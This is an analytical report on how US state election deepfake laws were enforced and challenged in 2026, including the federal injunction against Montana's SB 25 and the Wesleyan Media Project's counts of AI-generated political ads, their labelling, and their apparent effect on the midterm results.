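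Filing a complaint costs a candidate little. Goodwin needed a sworn statement, and in Kipp's case the state had to investigate and argue the case. A lawyer's letter costs more, and a defamation suit like Chaplik's can cost far more than most state legislative candidates raise. Some laws shift legal costs to the other side if the candidate wins. In Utah, for instance, a court can make the sponsor of an unlabelled ad pay the depicted person's reasonable legal fees on top of a fine of up to $1,000 per violation, according to a survey by the Wyoming Legislature (2024).

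Complaints also cost the accused money. The Independence Institute hired a lawyer and defended itself for months before it won. A think tank can afford that, but somebody who makes satirical videos at home may not be able to, and would have good reason to delete a lawful joke as soon as an official letter arrived. Colorado's minimum penalty is only $100 if the maker spent nothing promoting the video, so deleting it and paying the penalty might cost less than a successful defense.

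Reluctant officials don't explain why the laws went unused in most of these cases. Officials in Colorado and Oregon opened investigations within weeks of a complaint, and Vermont's attorney general went far enough that a judge intervened. Texas may be different. Charging a sitting lieutenant governor in the last weeks of his campaign, over a football joke and based on a disputed reading of a date, would have looked to many people like election interference. A sheriff or prosecutor could reasonably decide to wait, although waiting past election day would effectively settle the matter.

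In all three states where officials opened an investigation, a Democrat ran the investigating office and the ad mocked a Democrat. Critics of these laws had warned about this situation. The pattern doesn't prove bias, because Republicans and their allies made most of the prominent AI attack ads of 2026, and there is no sign that those offices ignored complaints about Democrats' ads. In Colorado, the hearing officer also rejected the state's case. Still, an early case against someone in the officials' own party would probably help the public trust these laws.

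### What a complaint does for the ad

A complaint also spreads the ad it targets. The Independence Institute's video was an ordinary think-tank video against a tax measure until Kipp's complaint got it onto CBS and into news reports for nearly four months. Lockwood's videos brought him more attention after he lost the primary than many losing candidates get during one. Van Orden made a separate video about Cooke's letter.

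The complainant also gets publicity, and may care about it more than the legal result. Goodwin's affidavit said that "no one is above the law in Texas", which is as much a campaign line as a legal one, and Mirto used the ads' removal to say that Patrick was avoiding debates. Dallas television covered the complaint in *Criminal complaint filed against Texas Lt. Governor Dan Patrick* (Freemon and Dial, 2026). Every such report also tells viewers that the video is fake. This resembles the counterspeech that judges in California and Hawaii preferred to a ban, except that here the law gave reporters a reason to cover the video.

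Publicizing a deepfake to correct it makes more sense when most of a candidate's voters have already seen the ad, because news coverage then mainly spreads the correction. If only a few thousand people on X have seen it, coverage mainly spreads the deepfake. The correction also may not undo the harm. Walker cites Cailin O'Connor of the University of California, Irvine, who says such ads can work even on viewers who know they are fake. The choice is hardest for a little-known candidate like Bichler, who can't count on news coverage of her denial to reach as many voters as her opponent's ads.

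### Ads that nobody made

These cases can't show how many deepfakes the laws prevented, and neither could the lack of cases under the 2019 laws. The disputes that become public are mostly those in which deterrence failed, so they give an incomplete picture of the laws' effect.

A few signs suggest that campaigns took the laws into account. Aric Nesbitt's tractor ad in Michigan mocked the required notice but included it, in wording close to what the election law suggests. Blakemore defended Patrick's ads partly by citing their dates, so someone in the campaign knew about the 30-day window, although they may have learned of it only after Goodwin complained. Hermani found in July that AI ads in Michigan had led to just one campaign finance complaint. Campaigns may have been labelling their ads, or hardly anyone may have thought a fine of up to $250 was worth a complaint.

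Other signs suggest that the laws deter few people. In its report on Patrick's ad, the San Antonio Current wrote that no law regulated AI in political ads, although Texas's law was by then seven years old. If local journalists haven't heard of the law, it is unlikely to worry many volunteers who make AI videos. Professional consultants are more likely to know about it, but they can also work out that the penalties are small and rulings are slow.

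Researchers could test for deterrence in Texas, where the law covers state races but not federal ones and, on the ordinary reading, applies only from 4 October. If deepfakes of opponents became rarer in state races after that date but continued in the US Senate race between Paxton and Talarico, the law would be a plausible explanation. There would be others, since the Senate race attracts far more money and outside groups than almost any state race, and campaigns change their ads in October for many reasons. Researchers would also have to check whether campaigns had replaced deepfakes of opponents with AI footage of anonymous crowds, which the law may not cover.

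Even a clear drop in the number of ads wouldn't show what kind had disappeared, since a forged confession and a harmless joke would each count as one ad. Dawn O'Brien's decision not to post AI images of Hawaii's governor is on record only because she sued over it.

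## September 2026: a federal judge limits enforcement of Montana's law

On 16 September 2026, 48 days before the midterms, a federal judge stopped Montana from enforcing its election deepfake law against Dan Bartel, a former Republican legislator, and his political committee, Accountability in State Government. Judge Susan Watters found that the law, SB 25, probably violated the First Amendment, but it stayed in force for every other campaign in the state.

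### What SB 25 covers

SB 25, a disclosure law, took effect on 1 October 2025, according to WashU Law's *Political Media*. It bars people and organisations "working in an official election capacity", a phrase it doesn't define, from paying for or sponsoring a deepfake of a candidate or party on the ballot unless the deepfake carries a notice.

Montana's law defines AI-made or manipulated media as a deepfake only if its maker intends to "injure the reputation" of a candidate or party, or to "otherwise deceive a voter". A reasonable person must also think that it shows something that didn't happen, or get a fundamentally different impression from it than from the original. A sponsor can break the law through negligence, if it "should have known" that the ad was a deepfake. California's AB 2839 and Hawaii's Act 191 required more than negligence.

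The restrictions apply within 60 days of "the initiation of voting". Bartel's lawyers expected the autumn window to open in September, which is right if voting starts on election day. If voting starts when ballots go out to military and overseas voters, which happens by 19 September, the window opened on 21 July. Texas's law is similarly ambiguous.

The notice must state that AI has "significantly edited" the material, which "depicts speech or conduct that falsely appears to be authentic or truthful". A printed notice must be in bold type of at least 12 points, and an audio notice must last at least eight seconds, which is more than half of a 15-second radio ad.

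A depicted candidate can sue or complain to the Commissioner of Political Practices, the state's campaign regulator. The first time the commissioner finds a complaint justified, the sponsor faces a civil penalty. A second finding goes to a county attorney for prosecution as a misdemeanor, and a third goes to prosecutors as a felony, with up to two years in prison and a $5,000 fine. A committee with no record could therefore face a felony case after three mailers in one primary.

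The law exempts news coverage, broadcasters paid to air an ad, and any deepfake that "constitutes satire or parody". Another version of the bill had "reasonably constitutes", but the enrolled text omits "reasonably".

### Pride flags, pronoun buttons and a gas pump

Bartel's committee sent mailers against three Republicans in the 2026 primaries. Two used real photographs of Jennifer Carlson, a former legislator running for the state House, and Eric Albus, a state representative running for the Senate. The committee added pride flags and pronoun buttons to the photographs and accused both candidates of funding a "woke agenda". The third criticised Representative Llew Jones's vote for a higher gas tax by showing him with a gas pump that spilled dollar bills and priced fuel at an "arm" and a "leg".

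In *Digitally altered political mailers spur lawsuit over Montana AI law*, Drew checked the votes behind the first two mailers. They said that Carlson and Albus had "joined every Democrat" in voting for a bill that funded arts groups. But the bill passed the Republican-controlled House 95 to 5 in 2023, and Bartel, then a state senator, voted for it too. His lawyer, Matthew Monforton, said Bartel now considered his vote a mistake. The claim about the vote may have been the most misleading part of the mailers, but it was ordinary text, which SB 25 doesn't regulate.

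Carlson's complaint to the commissioner, Chris Gallus, is dated 20 April. Nine days later, Gallus wrote to Bartel that he was investigating and set a deadline for a reply, according to AI Challenge Watch's case page, *Accountability in State Government v. Knudsen*. Albus also complained, and Gallus received a third complaint about the Jones mailer. On 6 May, Bartel and the committee sued Gallus, Attorney General Austin Knudsen and a county attorney in federal court.

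Carlson gave Drew a good defence of the law. It only required Bartel to disclose that he had altered her picture, and didn't forbid him to alter it or to lie about her. He could have sent the same mailer to the same voters with a one-line disclosure added.

Bartel objected to the wording of the required notice. In *Brief in Support of Plaintiffs' Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (Monforton and Schulman, 2026), his lawyers argue that it would make accurate information about a voting record look false. One of his planned autumn mailers attacked a state senator named Dunwell for voting to raise the gas tax, and it would have had to carry a notice that something on the page only seemed "truthful". This worry is reasonable, since Altay and Gilardi found that AI labels make people doubt true headlines as well as false ones. A notice stating only that AI had altered the photograph would have cast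 less doubt on the vote.

### The commissioner's decision before the hearing

The state first argued that Bartel had nothing to fear from the law. Its lawyers called the mailers "visual metaphors" that fell within the satire exemption, according to *Reply Brief in Support of Plaintiffs’ Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (Monforton and Schulman, 2026). On 20 August, four months after Carlson's complaint and one day before the injunction hearing, Gallus agreed. He declared that the mailers used "humorous or outlandish images" to criticise voting records, and that he would dismiss all three complaints.

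That conclusion is easier to accept for a gas pump full of cash than for a real photograph with a pronoun button added. A voter sorting the mail might well believe the photograph, though Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute's *Montana Election Regulator Concedes HLLI Client’s AI Political Mailers Are Protected Satire* (2026) describes the buttons as oversized. The institute represents Bartel and had also represented Christopher Kohls in the California and Minnesota cases.

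In the lawsuit, the regulator defended the mailers as jokes, while Bartel's own lawyers told the court that his mailers regularly used realistic AI content and that it was "entirely unclear" whether they counted as satire. If the exemption clearly covered the mailers, Bartel would have had trouble showing that the law threatened him.

Senator Janet Ellis, the Democrat who sponsored the bill, defended it in KTVQ's *Montana law restricting AI-generated political content heard in federal court* (2026). "It doesn't prohibit that from going up," she said. "It just requires disclosure." Adam Schulman, another of Bartel's lawyers, answered that candidates can rebut whatever an opponent sends out, and that free elections have always been "rough-and-tumble".

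### How Watters ruled

Watters first decided that Bartel and the committee had standing. According to Lutey (2026), in *Federal court blocks Montana’s AI campaign ad law*, the plaintiffs planned more AI mailers for the general election, and their fear of enforcement was legitimate because of the complaints in the primary and Gallus's response to them. In Minnesota, Kohls had lacked standing partly because he labelled his videos as parody, whereas Bartel put no label on his mailers.

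She then held that a live dispute remained even though Gallus planned to dismiss the complaints, so the case wasn't moot. Schulman had pointed out that the declaration covered three old mailers and "didn't speak to anything that could happen in the future". Gallus or a later commissioner might take a different view of a subtler image, and the commissioner couldn't stop candidates from suing on their own. Courts are generally wary of ending a case because an official backs down after being sued, since the official could start again once the case is over.

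On the First Amendment claim, Watters held that SB 25 discriminates by both content and viewpoint. Judges had already found that the California and Hawaii laws discriminate by content.

The viewpoint problem comes from the words "injure the reputation". Suppose two committees print the same AI-altered photograph of a legislator holding a pride flag. One mails it to conservative voters to turn them against her, and the other mails it to liberal voters to win her support. Neither expects anyone to think she really posed with the flag. The first committee intends to injure her reputation, so it needs a label if a reasonable person could still take the picture as real, but the second doesn't need one. The law treats the two mailings differently only because one committee opposes her and the other supports her.

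The definition also covers media meant to "otherwise deceive a voter", which would include a flattering forgery such as a fake river rescue. Montana could have cited this in reply, which would have narrowed the gap between how the law treats attacks and flattery but not closed it. Read literally, the law covers an attack if its maker intends to injure, but flattery only if its maker intends to deceive. Monforton and Schulman say the state didn't dispute that the law was viewpoint-based.

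The law therefore had to pass strict scrutiny. Everyone agreed that Montana has a compelling interest in protecting its elections, but Watters found that SB 25 wasn't narrowly tailored to that interest. The state had compared its required notice to the sponsor notices that the Supreme Court upheld under a milder test in *Citizens United*. Bartel's lawyers answered that a sponsor notice identifies who paid for an ad, whereas Montana's notice comments on the ad's message.

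The state also cited the Biden robocall and the number of other states with similar laws. Bartel's lawyers replied that New Hampshire had indicted the man behind the call under an ordinary voter suppression law, and that Montana has a comparable one. Their reply was weak because a jury had acquitted the man, which they didn't mention, and because it isn't clear that Montana's voter suppression law would cover a recorded voice telling people to stay home. By their own description, that law covers force, threats, coercion and undue influence.

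Their argument about evidence was stronger. Ellis had told a committee in January 2025 that she had "not heard of deepfakes being used in Montana". The state also argued that the law's definitions were clear because reasonable people can nearly always tell whether something is a deepfake. That suggests candidates could easily rebut a fake without the law.

Finally, the state objected that Bartel had waited too long, since he sued in May but didn't ask for an injunction until 17 July. Mary Franson had lost her bid for an injunction in Minnesota because she waited sixteen months. The Ninth Circuit, which covers Montana, treats delay more leniently in speech cases, and Bartel could argue he had no reason to hurry until the autumn window approached. Watters held that once a plaintiff raises a serious First Amendment question, the potential harm and the public interest favour an injunction too.

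### Why only two plaintiffs got protection

Bartel's lawyers had quoted a decision from earlier in 2026 in which the Ninth Circuit said that a content-based law that fails strict scrutiny is invalid against everyone. Watters nevertheless limited her order to Bartel and his committee, citing the Supreme Court's decision in *Trump v. CASA* (2025).

That case concerned President Trump's order restricting birthright citizenship, which several judges had blocked nationwide. The Court ruled 6–3 that federal judges probably have no power to issue such universal injunctions. An injunction may give the plaintiffs complete relief and incidentally benefit others, but it can't be broader than the plaintiffs need. Bartel could send his mailers without the judge also stopping Montana from enforcing its law against every other committee.

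A judge can conclude that a law is invalid in general and still have the power to help only the parties in the case, though the result looks strange. Bartel's lawyers had anticipated this and asked the judge to protect at least their clients.

For the last seven weeks of the campaign, Bartel's committee could mail unlabelled AI attacks without fear of state enforcement, while a candidate who wanted to respond with her own AI attack still had to label it. Ambarian (2026), in *Judge restricts enforcement of Montana law against AI 'deepfakes' in campaign ads*, reported that voters might see more AI in ads as a result, although the order reduced the legal risk for only one committee.

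Anyone else could have filed a similar suit, but Watters took 61 days to rule on Bartel's request. At that pace, a committee that applied the day after her order would have had its answer on 17 November, two weeks after the election. She could have ruled faster the second time because she had already answered the legal questions. The alternative to suing was to run an unlabelled ad and cite her reasoning if someone complained.

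Gallus's declaration may have been more useful to other campaigns than the injunction, because he had treated a fairly ordinary altered photograph as satire. Any committee could cite that in its own defence, although it didn't bind him in later cases.

As in California, the order bound only state officials, so a depicted candidate could still have sued Bartel in a Montana court.

Carlson had objected to the suit from the start. She told Drew in May that it was "rich in irony" that Republicans who had worked to rein in activist judges were asking one to overturn a law they might have broken.

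The state had 30 days to appeal to the Ninth Circuit. AI Challenge Watch's timeline of the case ends with the order of 16 September and lists no appeal. The injunction is preliminary, so Watters still has to reach a final judgment.

### Would a neutral version pass?

SB 25 avoided several faults of the laws that courts had already struck down. Unlike AB 2839, it allowed any deepfake that carried a label, and it exempted satire from the labeling requirement. Hawaii's law had no satire exemption. SB 25 also covered only people who pay for or sponsor campaign messages, so it didn't apply to ordinary social media users. The judge still limited its enforcement, which makes the ruling more worrying for states with disclosure laws than the California and Hawaii decisions were.

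Some of those states' laws have the same viewpoint problem. Michigan's election law covers only deepfakes meant to harm a candidate, and Florida's has a similar limit. Colorado's law has no such limit, but its notice contains the same phrase about falsely appearing "authentic or truthful", so a campaign there could object, as Bartel did, that the notice casts doubt on true statements.

Montana's legislature could fix the definition by deleting a few words, so that it covered any deepfake made with "the intent to deceive a voter". The law would then treat the forged bribery confession and the invented river rescue the same way. It would not cover Bartel's gas pump mailer, because nobody intended voters to think the pump was real.

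Making SB 25 neutral probably wouldn't be enough in the Ninth Circuit, where Hawaii's law failed even though it covered flattering fakes. SB 25 would still be content-based, and it would still treat news outlets and broadcasters more leniently than committees like Bartel's. It would face strict scrutiny again, and the state would need better evidence that counterspeech and existing laws are inadequate.

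The repair could matter more in other circuits, where a court might judge an AI label by the milder test used for sponsor notices. A state would then have a real chance of winning, but could lose that chance if its law required labels only on attacks.

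## May to November 2026: how many AI ads ran, how many were labelled, and the election results

By late October 2026, the Wesleyan Media Project had found 289 political ads made or enhanced with AI, which sponsors had spent more than $187 million showing. It had found less than $50,000 of such spending for the whole 2024 election cycle. The project's counts are the main public measure of how common AI ads became, but they don't show how many ads broke a state law or how many votes the ads changed.

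### How the researchers count

The Wesleyan Media Project, based at Wesleyan University in Connecticut, tracks political advertising across the country. Its staff search for ads that carry an AI notice and follow up reports from journalists and from AdImpact, a company that monitors political ads. They also watch ads themselves and check any that look AI-made. They use AdImpact's estimate of what the sponsor spent on each ad they find. The project said in September that its list covers broadcast television, streaming television and online ads (Wesleyan Media Project, 2026).

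The count of AI ads is a minimum, because an undisclosed AI background or narrator's voice can be easy to miss. Michael Franz, one of the project's directors, said in May that the researchers catch obvious deepfakes but miss subtler uses. His example of an obvious deepfake was an ad showing Barack Obama patting a Republican candidate for governor of Maine on the back while the candidate holds a pile of cash.

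The spending total also leaves out videos that people post for free. The Batman video supporting Spencer Pratt in Los Angeles had well over five million views on X by the day after the midterms (Wright, 2026, *The First AI Slop Election Is Over. The Slop Isn't Going Anywhere*). It would add nothing to the total unless somebody paid to promote it.

The total may overstate AI's importance in another way. An ad seems to count in full even if AI produced only a few seconds of it, so a $2 million ad with one AI-made shot would add $2 million. Nearly all of that money pays for airtime rather than production. The list also includes synthetic media that isn't an election deepfake, such as AI footage of an invented crowd.

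### From 33 ads to 289

The Wesleyan Media Project (2026) reported in late May that 20 of the 33 ads in its first count had appeared since the beginning of April. The count then grew about ninefold in five months.

| Date of release | AI ads found | Spending on them | Republican share of ads | Republican share of spending | Ads with an AI label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 28 May | 33 | $19.7 million | 70% | – | 48% |
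| 4 September | 164 | Just under $80 million | 80% | 83% | 31% |
| 15 October | 220 | Over $137 million | 81% | 88% | 27% |
| 29 October | 289 | Over $187 million | 82% | 90% | – |

The $137 million figure comes from the Wesleyan Media Project's *GOP Lead in Senate Spending Narrows* (2026), which covers spending up to 11 October. The number of ads and the label rate for that release come from Greenwood's *Political Advertisers Have Spent At Least $137 Million on AI-Generated Ads* (2026), and the Republican share of spending comes from EconoTimes' *AI-Assisted Political Ads Draw More Than $137 Million Ahead of U.S. Midterms* (2026).

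The $187 million AI total comes from Wesleyan Media Project's *Ad Spending Up Sharply in Senate Races* (2026), published five days before the vote. The Senate figures in the same release stop at 25 October, so the AI total probably leaves out the last nine days of the campaign, when sponsors were still buying a lot of airtime. After the election, journalists treated the figure as the total for the midterms. The project doesn't appear to have published a later count.

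Deck (2026), in *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms*, reported that spending had grown more than 3,000-fold since 2024. The multiple is large mainly because the 2024 figure is tiny. The project described its AI tracking as new in May 2026, so it may not have searched the 2024 ads as thoroughly. Even if the researchers had missed 99 percent of the 2024 spending, the true figure would have been about $5 million, and the 2026 total would still be 37 times as large.

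The AI ads on the list made up less than 3 percent of total ad spending for the cycle, which had passed $7 billion by late October. That total seems to cover only races for Congress and governor. TV Technology's *Study* reports a broader AdImpact projection of $11.6 billion for the whole cycle, which would put the share at 1.6 percent. A typical voter probably saw far more ordinary attack ads than AI ones.

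### Why most of the ads were Republican

Republican candidates and their allies spent about $169 million of the $187 million, or 90 percent, and ran 82 percent of the ads. Everyone else, including Democrats, independents and groups campaigning on issues, spent about $18 million. Deck wrote that Republican groups ran 90 percent of the ads, but that figure is their share of the spending.

Ad spending in the Senate races also favoured Republicans, but by far too little to explain their share of AI ads. Between 28 September and 11 October, sponsors spent $267 million on ads for Republican Senate candidates and $196 million on ads for Democrats, a 58 to 42 split, compared with 90 to 10 for AI ads.

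Professional habits also explain some of the gap between the parties. Axios' *GOP campaigns go all-in on AI* (2026) reported in April that many Democratic operatives worried about privacy and about what AI might do to their jobs. Republican strategists were already using it to simulate how voters would react to events such as the Iran war. In a survey by the American Association of Political Consultants, 83 percent of political professionals said they used AI at work at least weekly, up from 59 percent a year earlier. Republicans were more likely than Democrats to use it every day.

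Republican campaigns may also have had less reason to fear annoying their own supporters. The polling site FiftyPlusOne cites a survey in which 22 percent of Republicans called AI mostly good and 27 percent mostly bad, a slightly more favorable view than that of Americans overall. President Trump often posts AI images of himself, which has probably made such images more acceptable in his party.

Democrats also had a tactical reason to hold back. In October the Washington Post reported that they were avoiding AI ads and using their opponents' to argue that the Republican Party "doesn't care about the truth", as quoted in Political Wire's *Democrats Are Betting GOP's AI Ads Will Backfire* (2026). They would find it hard to make that argument while running deepfakes of their own. Polling suggested the argument might work. In a survey by the consultants' foundation, 95 percent of likely voters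 said a campaign shouldn't use AI to make a video of an opponent saying something the opponent never said.

Democrats ran some AI ads too. The project's percentages work out to about 6 Democratic AI ads found by May, 18 by early September and 38 by late October. Between September and late October, the Democratic number roughly doubled, while the Republican number rose by about 80 percent. The true gap between the parties may be smaller than the gap in the count. Reporters are more likely to cover a deepfake of an opponent than an AI-made street scene behind a candidate, so the researchers would undercount whichever party preferred the subtler uses.

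### Why an unlabelled ad isn't necessarily illegal

Less than two weeks before the vote, Rogelberg (2026) reported in *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads* that more than 70 percent of the AI ads had no AI notice. The law didn't require a notice on many of these ads. Ridout and Franz (2026), two of the project's directors, attributed much of the missing disclosure to the patchwork of state laws in *We've tracked $80M of spending on almost 170 AI-generated political ads*.

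Several of the best-known unlabelled ads were lawful, or probably lawful, for different reasons. The Senate Leadership Fund's ads depicting Jon Ossoff ran in Georgia, which has no election deepfake law, and John Cornyn's ad about Wesley Hunt was for a federal race, which Texas's law doesn't cover. In Colorado, a deepfake of a candidate in the general election could run without a label until 5 August. AI-made scenery needs a label in Michigan but not in Colorado or Florida. In most states with a law, a sponsor can claim that its ad is satire.

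A labelled ad can still be illegal. The Independence Institute's notice on its video of Cathy Kipp was too small and too brief to meet Colorado's rules, and Maryland bans some deepfakes even if they are labelled.

Some sponsors labelled ads that no state deepfake law required them to label. Michael Lee, the Republican majority leader of North Carolina's Senate, ran an ad called "Bonkers Bichler" that showed his opponent, the yoga teacher Jessica Bichler, tied in knots. It carried the notice "You guessed it! AI was definitely used to generate these silly video clips." Wright thought the notice was meant to make the ad seem like a harmless prank.

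### Why the labelled share fell

The share of AI ads with a label fell from 48 percent in May to 27 percent in mid-October. Campaigns may have become less willing to disclose AI, but a change in how the researchers found the ads could also explain much of the fall. In May the project's staff had only just begun checking ads themselves, so they relied heavily on press reports and on searches for AI notices. Those searches find only labelled ads, and the staff would have added more unlabelled ones as they checked more ads themselves.

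The autumn figures are harder to explain this way, because the staff had been checking ads for months. About 51 of the 164 ads on the September list had a label, as did about 59 of the 220 on the mid-October list. So only about eight of the 56 ads the researchers added in those six weeks had one. By then the 60-day and 90-day election windows were open in many states, and the laws should have been having their greatest effect. Some of the 56 may have been older ads that the researchers found late, and others may have run where no law applied. Even so, these figures show no rush to add labels as the election approached.

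Ads with bigger budgets were less likely to have a label. In September, unlabelled ads made up 69 percent of the list but 78 percent of the spending. Spending averaged roughly $550,000 per unlabelled ad and $350,000 per labelled ad. One possible reason is that the most expensive races tend to be for the US Senate, where campaigns have the best grounds for doubting that state label rules apply to them.

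### What a compliance rate would need

A compliance rate would measure how many of the ads that legally needed a label had an adequate one. To calculate it, researchers would have to work out, for each ad,

- in which states it ran, and on which dates,
- whether those states' laws covered the race and the sponsor,
- whether the AI content was of a kind the law regulates,
- whether an exemption applied, and
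- whether any label met the rules on wording, size and duration.

The share of ads needing a label that had one could differ greatly from 27 percent. Of the 220 ads in the mid-October count, about 59 had a label and 161 didn't. Suppose that 9 of the labelled ads and 120 of the unlabelled ones didn't need a label. Then 50 of the 91 ads that needed one had it, a compliance rate of 55 percent. If only 60 of the unlabelled ads didn't need one, the rate would be 50 of 151, or 33 percent. The numbers of ads that didn't need a label are invented, and both rates assume that every label met the state's rules, but the example shows how much the result depends on legal judgements that nobody seems to have made for the whole list.

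Broadcasts that cross state borders complicate the calculation. A Philadelphia television station also reaches viewers in New Jersey and Delaware, so one broadcast can fall under several states' laws, or it can be unclear which state's law applies. Researchers would do better to count each ad once for every state it was aimed at.

According to Greenwood, the AI ads ran in 34 states, but no state-by-state count appears to have been published. With such a count, researchers could compare the share of ads that were labelled in states with and without disclosure laws, which would be simpler than making a legal judgement on every ad. If the shares were about the same, the laws probably had little effect on labelling. A higher share in states with laws would be some evidence that they worked, although the two groups of states also differ in which party's groups advertise there and in how many federal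 races they have.

### The judgement after the election

In the spring, The Express Tribune reported that political strategists and experts thought the AI ads seemed effective. In September, Brumfiel (2026) wrote in *As campaign season gears up, AI-generated ads are everywhere* that it was unclear whether the ads would bring out voters. Ten days before the election, Dale Leal (2026) wrote in *Political ads made with AI break into the midterms campaign* that their electoral and social impact was not yet known.

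After the Democrats' victory, journalists were more certain about the ads' effect. NPR published its assessment under the headline "AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere" (Javaid, 2026). Wright concluded that the ads "clearly didn't resonate" with voters and saw the result partly as a rejection of the AI industry.

The main evidence is that many of the people the ads attacked won. James Talarico, one of the most deepfaked candidates of the year, won the US Senate race in Texas. Bichler beat Lee by 53 percent to 47. The Democrats gained seven Senate seats, going from 47 to 54, so they must also have held the seats they were defending, including Georgia and Michigan, where AI ads had targeted their candidates Ossoff and Abdul El-Sayed.

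These results rule out the strongest fears about AI ads. Deepfakes didn't win the Senate for the party that used them most, and a candidate whom several groups had deepfaked for months still won in Texas. But the results are weak evidence that the ads had no effect. Bichler won by six points, and nobody knows how she would have done without the ad. It could have lost her two points, gone unnoticed, or put voters off so much that it helped her.

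### Texas, Kentucky and two weak examples

In Texas, AI ads were a small part of a very expensive race. Citizens for Sanity paid a six-figure sum for the campaign that showed Talarico singing in a dress, according to the Washington Examiner's *AI deepfake ads invade midterm election campaigns* (2026). The Wesleyan Media Project (2026) found that all sides spent more than $112 million on ads in the race between 8 and 27 September alone, with 82.5 percent coming from outside groups.

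Talarico also had a long head start in advertising. Fortune (2026) reported that he and his allies spent nearly $30 million on ads from the Republican runoff in May until early September, while groups supporting Ken Paxton spent less than $3 million. Trump's political fund then put in $10 million. Paxton himself spent almost nothing on ads in September. Voters may have chosen Talarico because of his ads, Paxton's record or the national mood, and we can't tell from the vote total how much each mattered.

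Anyone judging by the spring primaries alone could have concluded that AI ads worked. Paxton ran an AI ad of Cornyn dancing with a Democrat and then beat him in the runoff. Cornyn had run an AI ad against Hunt, who didn't reach the runoff. In northern Kentucky, Representative Thomas Massie lost his primary on 19 May after a super PAC ran an AI ad depicting him in a fake affair.

Massie's defeat is no better evidence of how deepfakes affect election results than Talarico's victory. Trump had endorsed Massie's opponent, Ed Gallrein, and the two sides spent $33 million on the race. A group supporting Massie also ran an AI ad about Gallrein, so whichever of them won would have been the subject of a deepfake.

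Two of Wright's examples are even weaker. Jonathan Lockwood made AI ads about two Oregon Democrats, Representative Janelle Bynum and Governor Tina Kotek, who both won re-election in November. Lockwood had lost his Republican primary in May, so he wasn't running against either of them. Pratt lost the Los Angeles primary about a month after the Batman video appeared, but a Republican could do much better than expected in such a heavily Democratic city and still lose.

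### Why the results can't isolate an ad's effect

Republicans and their allies paid for most of the AI ads in 2026, and Republicans lost almost everywhere. Any technique that they used more than Democrats did would therefore seem to have failed, even if it had no effect on the results.

Outside groups spend the most against candidates who have a real chance of winning, so the candidates targeted by the most deepfakes are often strong. A campaign that is behind may also take more risks with its ads. For both reasons, AI ads would tend to appear in races that their sponsors lost, even if the ads helped a little.

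Wright's broader argument, that voters were rejecting the AI industry, has the same problem. Cost of living and taxes were the most common issues in ads for federal races. Voters may well have disliked both data centres and AI ads, but it would take surveys of individual voters to show that AI mattered to many of them.

An ad can also win votes without the AI in it making any difference. An ad saying that an opponent voted for higher taxes might win a few votes whether an actor, a photograph or a deepfake delivers the message. To measure what the deepfake adds, a campaign could make two versions of the same ad, one with AI and one without, and randomly choose which to show in each of 40 media markets. A consistent difference in the vote would then probably be due to the AI, though 40 markets might be too few to detect a small effect. No campaign is known to have published a test like this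 in 2026.

Using AI may make sense for a campaign if the ad is as persuasive as a conventional one and much cheaper to make. Evidence that AI ads didn't sway voters would therefore not be enough to make campaigns give them up.

### Effects on trust

AI ads could harm an election without changing who wins, by making voters doubt everything they see. Axios described this risk in September, writing of people who assume content is fake until somebody proves otherwise. Such doubt would help a politician deny a genuine recording.

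In a Marist poll from March 2026, 85 percent of Americans thought AI-made political content would spread misinformation about the midterms, according to FiftyPlusOne. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll from May, only 10 percent said AI had a positive effect on society. In the consultants' survey, voters objected even to some uses that don't involve an opponent, and 84 percent said a campaign shouldn't use AI to imitate its own candidate's voice.

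The March and May polls came before most of the AI ads, and all three surveys measure what people feared or disapproved of. They don't show that the ads reduced trust in political video. To test that, researchers would need to survey the same people before and after the campaign and compare those who saw many AI ads with those who saw few.

The ads may instead have reduced trust in the people who ran them, as Democrats hoped, but this effect is also hard to separate from that of the rest of the campaign. The Wesleyan Media Project found that federal ads in the 2026 general election mentioned government ethics more than in any of the last eight election cycles, and that ads supporting Democrats were much more likely to raise the subject. Deepfakes may have led some voters to distrust Republicans, but those voters had also heard many other reasons to.

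### Plans for 2028

Republican strategists don't seem to think AI ads are a mistake. They told Javaid that campaigns are still learning how to use them and have a lot left to try. Wright also expects the ads to return in 2028, with better tactics.

Some of the changes may involve targeting and phone calls more than realism. *Postmortem of AI ads* (Javaid, 2026) reports that AI companies gathered data during the 2026 campaign that will help them aim future ads at very specific audiences. In April one Republican operative told Axios that AI agents would eventually phone voters and urge them to support the party's candidates.

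Both would be harder to monitor than a television ad. Bichler could object to "Bonkers Bichler" because she could find out about it. If a campaign showed a thousand versions of an ad to a thousand small groups, the person it attacked and the researchers who count AI ads might never see most of them. Most state deepfake laws wouldn't cover a phone agent that speaks in an invented voice, because it depicts no real person. The federal rule that requires consent for robocalls with AI voices could still apply.
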